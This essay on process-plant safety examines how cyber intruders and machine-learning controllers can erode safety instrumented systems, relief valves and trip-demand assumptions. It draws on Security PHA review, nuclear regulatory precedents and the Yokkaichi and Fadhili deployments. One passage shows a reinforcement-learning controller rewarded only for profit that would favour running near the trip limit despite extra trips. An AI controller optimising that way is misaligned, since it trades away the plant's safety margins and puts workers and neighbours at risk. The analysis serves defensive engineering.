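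An intruder who can't alter a relief valve over a network can still change the conditions it works under. Several relief valves often discharge into one header, a shared pipe that leads to the flare. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance mentions headers that designers did not size for the worst case from all sources at once. A designer may reasonably judge that an accident is unlikely to make many vessels need relief together. But someone who controls the BPCS could upset many vessels at the same time, and so might a faulty optimiser that sets the targets for several units. Every valve could then open correctly while the header restricts the flow.

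### Reviewing the hazard study

For a plant's hazard study, or process hazard analysis (PHA), a team usually goes through the plant section by section and considers deviations such as high pressure or reverse flow. The team treats the safeguards as independent, but O'Brien (2023) points out in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* that one attack can compromise several of them.

Security PHA Review is Marszal's method for checking the finished study for such attacks. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, describes the steps for each scenario:

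1. The analyst decides whether someone in control of the plant's computers could produce the cause. A control loop failure counts, but a mistake with a hand valve does not.
2. The analyst does the same for each safeguard. Marszal generally counts control loops, safety instrumented functions (SIFs) and operator responses to alarms as reachable. An operator can't respond if an intruder has disabled the alarm and frozen the reading on the screen.
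3. If the cause or any one safeguard is out of reach, the analyst moves on to the next scenario.
4. Otherwise, the analyst takes the severity of the consequences from the study and uses the company's risk criteria to assign an IEC 62443 security level. If that level is too hard to achieve, the team can add a safeguard that no network reaches.

Each zone of the control system then gets the highest security level that any of its scenarios requires. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*, the method in ISA's technical report TR84.00.09, like that of Marszal's company, identifies scenarios in which an attacker can reach both the cause and all the barriers.

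Marszal's example is a reactor in which a chemical feed reacts with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so a control loop injects cool hydrogen between the beds. If that loop closes its valve, the next bed overheats, the reaction speeds up, and the temperature rises until the vessel or its pipes fail. The safeguards are two alarms and a programmable SIF, and an intruder could reach all three. If the failure would cause a fire that might kill one person, the required security level under the review is 2, which the plant can manage. If it would release a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the site, the required level is 4, which few plants could meet without expensive changes.

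A relief valve can't stop this runaway, and a vessel rated for a higher temperature would only delay the failure, because the reaction has no upper temperature limit. Marszal instead adds an analog copy of the SIF. It uses the spare element of a dual temperature sensor, an analog transmitter, and a relay that cuts power to the shut-off valve's solenoid when the transmitter's current passes a set value. If an intruder freezes the programmable controller's output, the relay can still close the valve.

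This copy solves the security problem but adds less reliability than a separate trip would. Both sensor elements sit in the same protective tube, and both circuits close the same valve, so neither can stop the flow if that valve seizes.

### Applying the review to the example vessel

Because the example vessel's relief valve is out of an intruder's reach, Marszal's procedure sets no security requirement for the overpressure scenario.

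That result doesn't show the risk is acceptable. The relief valve fails once in a hundred demands, so each attack that defeats the other two layers has a 1% chance of bursting the vessel. Such attacks would have to occur no more than once in 1,000 years to keep the bursts they cause to no more than one in 100,000 years, and nobody can show that attacks on a real plant are that rare.

A relay trip with its own pressure switch and shut-off valve would help much more than another programmable layer. If it had a PFD of 0.0077 and failed independently of the relief valve, it would cut the chance of a burst to 0.0077% per attack. The vessel could then face one such attack about every eight years and stay within the same limit.

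The owner could also remove the hazard. Marszal's *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack* suggests piping that can withstand more pressure than the pump can develop. It also lists a relief path back to the pump's inlet and a relay that disconnects the pump when its motor draws an abnormal current. If the example vessel is fed by a pump, using a pump that can't exceed 105 bar would make overpressure from the feed impossible, whatever the learned controller did. It would not protect against a chemical reaction that raises the pressure by itself.

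The result also depends on the original hazard study. Marszal argues that such a study covers practically any deviation the team can think of, but teams usually assume one thing goes wrong at a time. They may leave out combinations, such as many relief valves opening together, because these are unlikely to happen by accident. A security review should therefore include combinations of upsets that someone in control of the whole BPCS could cause.

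### The backup that British regulators wanted

Nuclear power provides a precedent for a non-programmable backup. The UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted for British approval, originally relied on two computer platforms for protection. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) criticises this arrangement as overly complex and highly interconnected, with both platforms originally developed by the same company. Systems of a lower safety class could also write data to the main protection system.

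EDF and AREVA had claimed a PFD of 0.00001 for the common parts of one platform and 0.0001 for the other. The regulator thought these figures very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate, and raised a formal issue in April 2009. The companies weakened their claims to 0.0001 and 0.01, and added a non-computerised safety system, with a claimed PFD of 0.001, to take over if both platforms failed completely. The main protection system would send data out over the network but not receive any, and the companies would have to justify each exception.

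Multiplying either set of figures gives one failure in a billion demands, so on paper the backup exactly makes up for the lower reliability claimed for the computers. But the regulator required the companies to justify the figures in combination, taking account of systematic failures. The companies' later analysis supports this caution, because it showed that the two computer platforms shared hardware and software components, which the companies proposed to replace or avoid.

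The regulator also found that the protection systems shared equipment, including modules that process sensor signals, some of which were computer-based. The companies proposed using different types of module for different parts of the plant. Without that change, one fault in signal processing might have sent wrong readings to both the computers and their backup.

Non-computerised systems are appealing partly because they are easier to test. A simple relay circuit has so few states that engineers can check all of them. For the computerised main protection system, the companies planned 50,000 tests to support the claimed failure probability of 0.0001 per demand. Of these, 46,500 would be statistical tests on one of the system's four divisions. If all 46,500 succeed and fairly represent real demands, they support the claim with 99% confidence.

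In *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation demanded a safety case for the backup. It allowed field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal circuits engineers configure with software tools, but not microprocessors. "Non-computerised" is therefore a looser requirement than "hardwired".

### What the American policy requires

The US regulator has a similar concern but doesn't insist on a particular technology. It adopted a policy on common cause failure in digital protection in 1993 and revised it in 2023. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the current text, which requires an applicant to assess whether one fault could disable several layers. If such a failure would significantly raise the plant's risk and the applicant can't show that other measures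 deal with it, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.

The backup may perform the same function or a different one, automatically or by hand, if it acts in time and is unlikely to suffer the same failure. It doesn't have to be safety-grade. The policy also calls for independent and diverse displays and manual controls in the main control room, but these don't have to be hardwired, and an applicant may propose an equally safe alternative.

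Both regulators mainly wanted to guard against hidden faults in software and digital equipment. NRC guidance uses the term "common cause failure" only for the effects of latent design defects, which normal testing may miss because most digital systems are too complex to test fully. The British regulator objected to complexity, connections between systems and unprovable reliability claims. Applying these precedents to attackers is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for a backup without software, which an intruder cannot reprogram. A diverse digital backup would satisfy the American policy but still be open to someone with access to both systems.

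### Hazards outside the trip's measurements

A trip acts only on the quantities its designers chose, although engineers often call the SIS the final barrier. The example trip measures pressure. Steel weakens when hot, so a fire or an overheated feed could make the vessel fail below 100 bar even with the trip working perfectly. A temperature sensor would help, but it measures only the place where it is installed, and a catalyst bed can overheat in one spot away from the sensor.

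Designers add trips only for the hazards they consider credible, because each trip needs a limit and regular tests and can stop the plant by mistake. Two trips that each cause one spurious shutdown every ten years together cause one every five years on average. A learned controller may still move the process into a condition that the designers never analysed and that no trip covers.

Slow damage is harder still to catch with a trip. In a simple cylindrical vessel, the pressure the wall can safely hold is roughly proportional to its thickness. If corrosion removes 15% of the thickness that the design relies on, the example vessel's limit drops from 110 bar to about 94, which is below the trip point. Designers include a margin, so the vessel wouldn't necessarily burst at 94 bar, but the trip and the relief valve would no longer protect that margin. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance,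 analysts should check whether the design allows for corrosion and whether the site has a programme to manage it. Inspectors can find such damage by measuring the wall, long before it shows up in the pressure readings.

A plant can also make a bad product without crossing any process limit. A learned optimiser could save energy by shortening a reaction, leaving an impurity that makes the product unsafe for the customer. Pressure and temperature would stay normal, and only a laboratory test or another check on the product would catch the impurity.

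### When stopping is not safe

A trip can close a feed valve, but it can't stop a reaction among chemicals already in the vessel. A batch reactor may need cooling and stirring long after the feed has stopped. Nuclear fuel also keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a reactor's protection system has to start emergency equipment as well as stop the chain reaction.

Functions of this kind often need power to act, a design engineers call "energise to trip". A cut cable would safely close the example vessel's shut-off valve, but one could also keep a cooling pump from starting, and nobody may notice until the pump is needed. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance suggests considering a local manual way to put equipment in its safe state if losing power doesn't do so. If shutdown requires steps in a certain order, the emergency stop may also have to run through the programmable safety controller,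 and the plant then loses the advantage of a button that works without the controller.

A forced trip can itself do harm. Closing a valve quickly in a long liquid pipeline can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipe, and stopping one unit can starve or overload the next. Under the guidance, designers should therefore specify process states or sequences that the SIS must avoid. The guidance also notes that some heating processes need the flow reduced only to less than 10% within a minute, which would be gentler than an immediate stop. American nuclear reviewers similarly treat unwanted actions by a digital protection system as possible initiating events, because a false command can start a dangerous sequence.

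An attacker who can't disable a fail-safe trip may still be able to cause one by cutting the power, even if the trip is non-programmable. Restarting after a trip has its own risks. The guidance mentions hazards that occur only during start-up, when staff are always present, and warns that people may gather near equipment to investigate a developing problem. The plant has to make sure that its shutdown and restart procedures are safe even after repeated trips.

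### What comes after the trip

In the example plant, the relief valve backs up the SIS by opening at 110 bar if the trip fails. Further measures limit the harm if the relief valve fails too. Walls around storage tanks can hold a spill, water sprays can cool nearby equipment, and distance protects people in offices and homes. Gas alarms, fire crews and evacuation come last.

These measures don't make a release less likely, and each has limits. A wall can hold a liquid spill but not a gas cloud. People can evacuate only if they are warned early enough, and a vessel may burst too suddenly for that. Some measures also depend on the plant's computers. If the gas alarms, sirens and spray pumps run through the same network as the BPCS, an attacker who causes a release may also be able to silence the warning and stop the water. The hazard study review can cover this equipment too, and a siren with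 its own battery and a manual switch is a cheap safeguard that can't be disabled over a network.

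## What growing reliance on machine learning does to the safety system

Machine-learning control can remove some of the protection an SIS provides, even if the plant changes none of the system's transmitters, relays or valves. The calculations that justify a trip include assumptions about how often the control system loses control, which other safeguards act before the trip, how well operators respond, and how engineers chose the trip point. Machine learning can undermine each of these assumptions without any attack or equipment fault.

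### More demands on the same trip

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a white paper from the Japanese automation supplier, reports that years normally pass between demands on a trip, because controls, alarms and operators keep the process within its operating window. This demand rate depends partly on how close to the limit the plant runs, but engineers often treat it as fixed. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, for example, derives it from the frequency of the failures that could set off a trip.

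Better control lets a plant run closer to its limits. Yokogawa (2022) describes this as a benefit of conventional advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to adjust the targets of ordinary control loops. A learned controller that steadies the process offers the same opportunity. Suppose a learned controller halves the normal fluctuations in the example vessel's pressure, and the owner then raises the target from 80 to 90 bar. Normal fluctuations are no more likely than before to reach the 100-bar trip point. But steadier control may do little about a sudden surge in the feed. If surges of more than 20 bar occur once in ten years and surges of more than 10 bar occur once a year, the higher target raises the demand rate from 0.1 to 1 a year.

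The way engineers train a controller can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a score its designers define. Suppose running at 90 bar instead of 80 earns an extra $2,000 a day, and each trip costs $200,000 in lost production. If the score counts only money, running at 90 bar scores $130,000 a year higher even with three extra trips. The designers have to include the risk of each demand in the score or set an upper limit on the target.

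To see what extra demands do, take a single-channel trip with one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, or 0.00876 a year, which is slightly better than the example trip used so far. With a yearly proof test, its PFD is 0.0044. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for how often the hazardous event occurs:

H = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is the trip's failure rate, D the number of demands a year and T the test interval. On average, a hidden failure occurs halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half an interval. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one demand arrives during that time, when the trip cannot respond. The formula is an approximation, and averaging over every possible moment of failure gives slightly lower results, such as 0.0032 instead of 0.0034 at one demand a year.

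| Demands a year | Overpressure events a year, from demand rate × PFD | Overpressure events a year, from King's formula | Burst frequency with the relief valve, using King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 | once in 234,000 years |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | once in 29,000 years |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0055 | once in 18,000 years |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0087 | once in 11,000 years |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0088 | once in 11,000 years |

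Raising the demand rate from 0.1 to 1 a year makes a burst eight times as likely, even with the same trip. This trip can meet the company's limit of one burst in 100,000 years only if demands come no more than about once every four years.

The simple multiplication gives impossible results at high demand rates. At 100 demands a year, it predicts an overpressure every two or three years, although the trip fails only once in 114 years. As King points out, the hazardous event can't happen more often than the trip fails. With frequent demands, almost every hidden failure ends in an overpressure because a demand occurs before the technicians find the failure. The yearly proof test then adds very little protection, and the trip's failure rate is a better measure of protection than its PFD.

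Using the low-demand formula by mistake is expensive rather than dangerous, because it overstates the risk. King describes a safety function on an oil and gas project that would face about 22 demands a year. The low-demand calculation called for SIL 2, but the correct one showed that SIL 1 was enough. It is dangerous, however, to keep using the old demand rate after a new controller has changed it.

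### When the low-demand figures stop applying

HSE allows the usual PFD equations only if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. A plant that tests its trip every three years would therefore reach this second limit at two demands in three years. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, considers the distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary, and nothing physical changes at exactly one demand a year.

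Moving from low to high demand changes what the plant has to install. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* that a SIL 2 function may have a single channel if it faces low demand, but must tolerate one faulty device if it faces high demand. If demands are frequent, the example vessel needs a trip that fails dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years, or about 0.00000011 times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band for high demand. The single-channel trip fails at nearly nine times that rate, so the owner would need a much more reliable trip with a second channel.

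For high demand, the standard allows engineers to use either PFD or dangerous failures per hour, but according to Lundteigen and colleagues it doesn't explain how to choose. The choice can matter a great deal. In their example of a safety function that opens a valve to relieve a drum in a flare system, using PFD means that 2 demands a year require about 4 proof tests a year, and 20 demands require about 36. If the tolerable event frequency were ten times lower, 20 demands a year would require a test almost every day. The researchers consider such testing unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves would wear out the equipment, and recommend giving some credit when the function responds correctly to a real demand.

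Real demands are especially useful as tests if a trip has two channels. If one channel has failed, the other still stops the process, and staff can discover and repair the fault. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) simulated such a system and found a range in which more frequent demands made hazardous events rarer, because they revealed single failures sooner. Between low and high demand, the standard PFD formula greatly overstated the risk, while the standard formula for high demand could understate it.

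The benefit depends on staff recording each demand and checking both channels afterwards. A successful trip shows only that at least one channel worked, so if operators restart the plant quickly and nobody checks the other channel, any fault in it stays hidden.

### What plants under learned control have reported

The best documented case of learned control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials now owns the column, which used to belong to the chemical company JSR. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not achieved both.

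A reinforcement learning controller developed by Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology ran the column for 35 days from 17 January 2022, setting the valves directly and producing no substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would formally adopt the controller after it had run the column for almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that the controller has operated for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control.

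The team trained the controller on a simulator and compared its behaviour with past and live plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the team let the controller move the valves itself, within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the controller at any time.

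An interlock blocks or stops an action unless certain conditions are met. The control system at Yokkaichi contains its own interlocks and works alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment. Readers can't tell from the public accounts which interlocks belong to an independent SIS, so they can't judge how much protection would remain if the whole control system failed.

Control Global and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* also don't report how often the column's safety functions had to act, before or after the change. Yokogawa sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage. Even four years without such a demand would only show, with 95% confidence, that the column's demand rate is below about 0.75 a year. The 35-day test was far too short to show anything about that rate.

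Aramco and Yokogawa have since installed several learned controllers in the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the controllers cut the use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the acidic gases, by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%. The plant's safety and interlock functions stayed "fully intact". The results are preliminary, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* noted that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

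Operators at Fadhili also report a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. A steadier process may well mean fewer demands, but the number of interventions doesn't measure demands. Operators may step in less because the process needs less attention, or because they have come to leave it to the controller, so it is uncertain whether learned control raises or lowers demand rates in practice. A plant can get an early indication by counting how often the pressure passes a mark below the trip point, such as 95 bar in the example vessel, because this happens more often than a trip.

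Other plants use models that only advise. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses models at its Marl and Antwerp sites to recommend operating conditions, and engineers and operators decide whether to follow them. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the company is also developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. The models would then become a source of demands on the safety system, so the plant would need to review its trips before making the connection. Suppliers are also moving toward automatic control. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (June 2026) reported a product for the petrochemicals company Borouge International.

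### Credit for a detector, and excuses for a controller

A plant that counts a machine-learning detector or adviser as a protection layer may accept a less reliable trip in return. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction a plant can claim for such a layer to a factor of 10, and even that claim needs evidence.

BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a Honeywell system at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, that warns operators of developing problems. In early results, it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Such warnings are useful and could reduce demands on the SIS. But even if those were the only events during the pilot, five successes out of five are compatible with a system that misses up to 45% of events. Supporting a risk reduction factor of 10 would take 29 successes without a miss.

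A hazard study can also count the same person twice. The machine-learning system warns an operator, who then has to act. If the study already credits the operator's response to the ordinary alarm, an earlier warning gives that person more time but doesn't add an independent layer of protection, because the operator could misjudge the situation both times.

The opposite mistake is to test the controller less because the plant has an SIS. When Yokogawa asked staff at Yokkaichi whether they had been concerned about AI controlling the plant, they said they had "no worries at all", because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI. The team did test the controller thoroughly, so there is no sign that this confidence made them careless. But a team under more time pressure could rely on the same confidence instead of testing.

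Engineers chose the example vessel's trip on the assumption that the controller would fail once in ten years. If the owner skipped tests of the controller because the trip is there, the reasoning would be circular, since the owner would be using the trip first to reduce the risk from a reasonably good controller and then to justify a worse one.

### Operators' skills

The Yokkaichi staff also relied on being able to stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for those two valves meant an operator making an adjustment every 15 minutes. That is about 35,000 adjustments a year, so over four years the controller has replaced about 140,000 decisions that gave operators practice.

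Yokogawa presents this as a safety benefit because the column no longer needs highly experienced operators day and night, which prevents human errors. But in their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety-related information if the AI misses it. Both views can be right, because a plant may have fewer everyday mistakes but also fewer people who can take over when the AI fails.

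When operators lose skill, a trip can face more demands. Suppose the example vessel has one upset a year that develops slowly enough for an operator to correct, and operators used to correct nine out of ten of these upsets. The trip then faced 0.1 demands a year. If operators correct only half after several years of automatic operation, the trip faces 0.5 demands a year, and overpressure events become about 4.5 times as frequent, even though the SIS would still pass every proof test.

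CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear. It also wants plants to maintain their staff's skills in running the equipment without AI. The Yokkaichi plant could do this by having each shift run the column manually from time to time, which would use some extra steam. Operators could train on a simulator without using that steam, but only for the situations its developers included.

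### Pressure to bypass the trip

Frequent plant trips are unpopular, even if every one is justified. If a learned controller holds the vessel at 90 bar, more brief pressure peaks will reach the trip point of 100 bar. Operators may see these trips as a nuisance, since the pressure might have fallen by itself, and ask for a higher trip point or a bypass. Learned detectors give them another reason to ask if they raise false alarms. CISA warns that such alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime or further mistakes, and it lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of AI in plants. It gives no figures, so it is uncertain how common bypassing is at plants with learned controllers.

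Even short bypasses raise the PFD substantially. A trip with a PFD of 0.0044 is unavailable for about 38 hours a year. Five bypasses of eight hours each add another 40 hours and double the PFD. If staff bypass the trip for 1% of the year, or three and a half days, the PFD rises to 0.0144 and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

These figures also depend on bypasses and demands being unrelated, but people are most likely to ask for a bypass when the process is unsettled, which is when the trip is most likely to be needed. A plant can reduce this risk by recording every bypass, limiting how long it lasts, and returning the learned controller to a lower target, or switching it off, until the trip is back in service.

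### Data that leaves the plant

The most valuable data for training learned controllers and detectors often comes from safety equipment, because it shows how the process behaved near its limits. Exporting this data can create a new connection to the SIS. A permanent inbound connection would give an attacker a route into the plant, so CISA recommends that the plant push data to the AI system rather than let that system fetch it. CISA also recommends a one-way transfer where the data has to cross into a business network.

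Pushing data out protects the SIS from incoming commands, but others may still learn about the system from the data. CISA lists safety-related information, logic diagrams and network diagrams among the engineering data that attackers value most, and says this data stays useful to them for a long time. Pressure readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer. An export that contained trip points, bypass records and test dates would let an attacker see when a safety function was weakest. The example vessel's controller needs pressure and flow readings but not bypass records.

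Some suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, which may then need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to find out what each product contains, where its models run, and whether it works without a continuous connection, and to keep the right to switch AI features off. A cautious buyer would switch off AI features in a safety transmitter or controller unless the supplier could show that they can't affect the trip.

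### AI tools in safety engineering

Myklebust and colleagues envisage AI assistants for hazard analysis that would draw on past studies to keep new ones consistent, and point out conflicting assumptions. Other assistants would classify failures and demands, help find root causes, and convert the safety requirements into a form that other software can read.

Mistakes in this work can distort the failure and demand rates used to assess a trip. Suppose an assistant classifies half of the example trip's hidden dangerous failures as harmless. The recorded rate of these failures is then half the true rate. A second tool uses the recorded rate to schedule proof tests and calculates that a test every two years is enough. The records still show a PFD of 0.0044, but the true figure is 0.0088. If the assistant also labels real demands as routine shutdowns, staff won't notice that the learned controller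 is causing more of them.

Using one tool for both control and safety creates a more direct danger. Suppose engineers ask a language model to draft the control program, the trip logic and the proof test procedure for the vessel, and it takes the design limit from an outdated drawing that gives 130 bar instead of 110. It might then propose a target of 100 bar and a trip at 120, which is above the real limit. Because all three documents rely on the same wrong limit, they agree with each other, and a technician who applies 120 bar during the test and sees the valve close will record a pass.

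Engineers can make this mistake without AI. But when different people write the documents, a disagreement between the documents often exposes the error. A tool that makes everything consistent can remove that warning. The assistant that looks for conflicting assumptions would help, provided it compares the drafts with an independent source, such as the vessel's nameplate or the original design calculation. An engineer who hasn't seen the tool's answer can also calculate the trip point, which takes little time for a single pressure limit and keeps one error from entering both layers.

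### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners published the fullest official advice on these problems on 3 December 2025. They ask owners to understand AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. In its summary of the guidance, the US National Security Agency, one of the nine agencies behind it, advises plants to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA 2025). The guidance is voluntary and doesn't replace any legal duty.

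The table applies its main recommendations to the example vessel.

| Recommendation | What it could mean for the example vessel |
|---|---|
| Large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions | No language model decides whether to trip, changes the trip point or approves a bypass |
| Push data out of the plant, without permanent inbound access | Pressure readings leave through a one-way link, and new versions of the model go through the plant's normal change procedure |
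| Be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control | An ordinary pressure controller takes over if the learned one leaves set bounds |
| Limit active control by AI without a person in the loop | An operator approves each change of target, although nobody can approve every valve movement |
| Test away from the live process first | The team uses a simulator, then real controller hardware that isn't connected to the process |
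| Add AI failures to safety and incident procedures | The hazard study includes a learned controller that freezes with the feed valve open |

CISA's firmest advice is against using language models to make safety decisions, because it considers them unreliable and prone to inventing plausible but false information. It doesn't say whether drafting a trip setting for an engineer to approve counts as making a safety decision. A sensible test is whether the engineer's review could have caught a wrong setting. An engineer who only checks that the draft looks reasonable could miss a plausible error, so the model has in effect made the decision.

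Reverting to conventional automation can be difficult. The Yokkaichi team chose its column because conventional automation didn't work well there, so the only fallback is manual control. The example vessel could revert to an ordinary controller, but engineers may have tuned that controller for 80 bar. If the learned controller has been running the vessel at 90 bar, the ordinary one could take over in conditions in which nobody has tested it. The ordinary controller therefore needs regular trials, and plant staff have to decide in advance which pressure it will target.

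The Yokkaichi and Fadhili controllers also go further than the agencies prefer. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. At Yokkaichi, operators monitor the column and can intervene, but the controller doesn't wait for their approval. Acting without approval is easier to defend for a column that operators used to adjust every 15 minutes than for a vessel that can go from normal pressure to its trip point in 20 seconds.

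### Fixed limits and moving ones

CISA writes in the guidance that, as a plant's processes mature, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to detecting anomalies, including increasingly sophisticated faults. This appears to conflict with the idea of a fixed trip. The guidance uses "safety" to mean functional safety, so a supplier could quote the remark to support replacing the vessel's 100-bar limit with a learned detector.

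The context suggests a narrower meaning, since the remark comes in a passage about monitoring AI systems for drift, unsafe model changes and security problems, and it doesn't mention the SIS. Some suppliers already offer products of this kind for alarms. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes models that learn the normal relationships among thousands of process variables and report departures from them. The company says these models supplement fixed alarm thresholds rather than replace them.

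An anomaly detector can miss gradual changes because its baseline may shift with the plant. Suppose a simple detector raises an alarm when a vessel's pressure is more than four standard deviations above its average for the past 90 days. With an average of 80 bar and a standard deviation of 2 bar, the alarm point is 88 bar. If an optimiser slowly raises the average to 95 bar, the alarm point rises to 103 bar. The detector would then respond only after the trip, and it would never have flagged the gradual increase.

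A fixed trip limit doesn't shift in this way, because the vessel's strength doesn't depend on how the plant has been running lately. The example plant can use both by letting the detector warn operators or reduce the feed at lower pressures, while the trip still acts at 100 bar regardless of the detector's output. Any later increase in that limit should be based on the vessel's design and the time the valve needs to close, not on what a model has learned to classify as normal.
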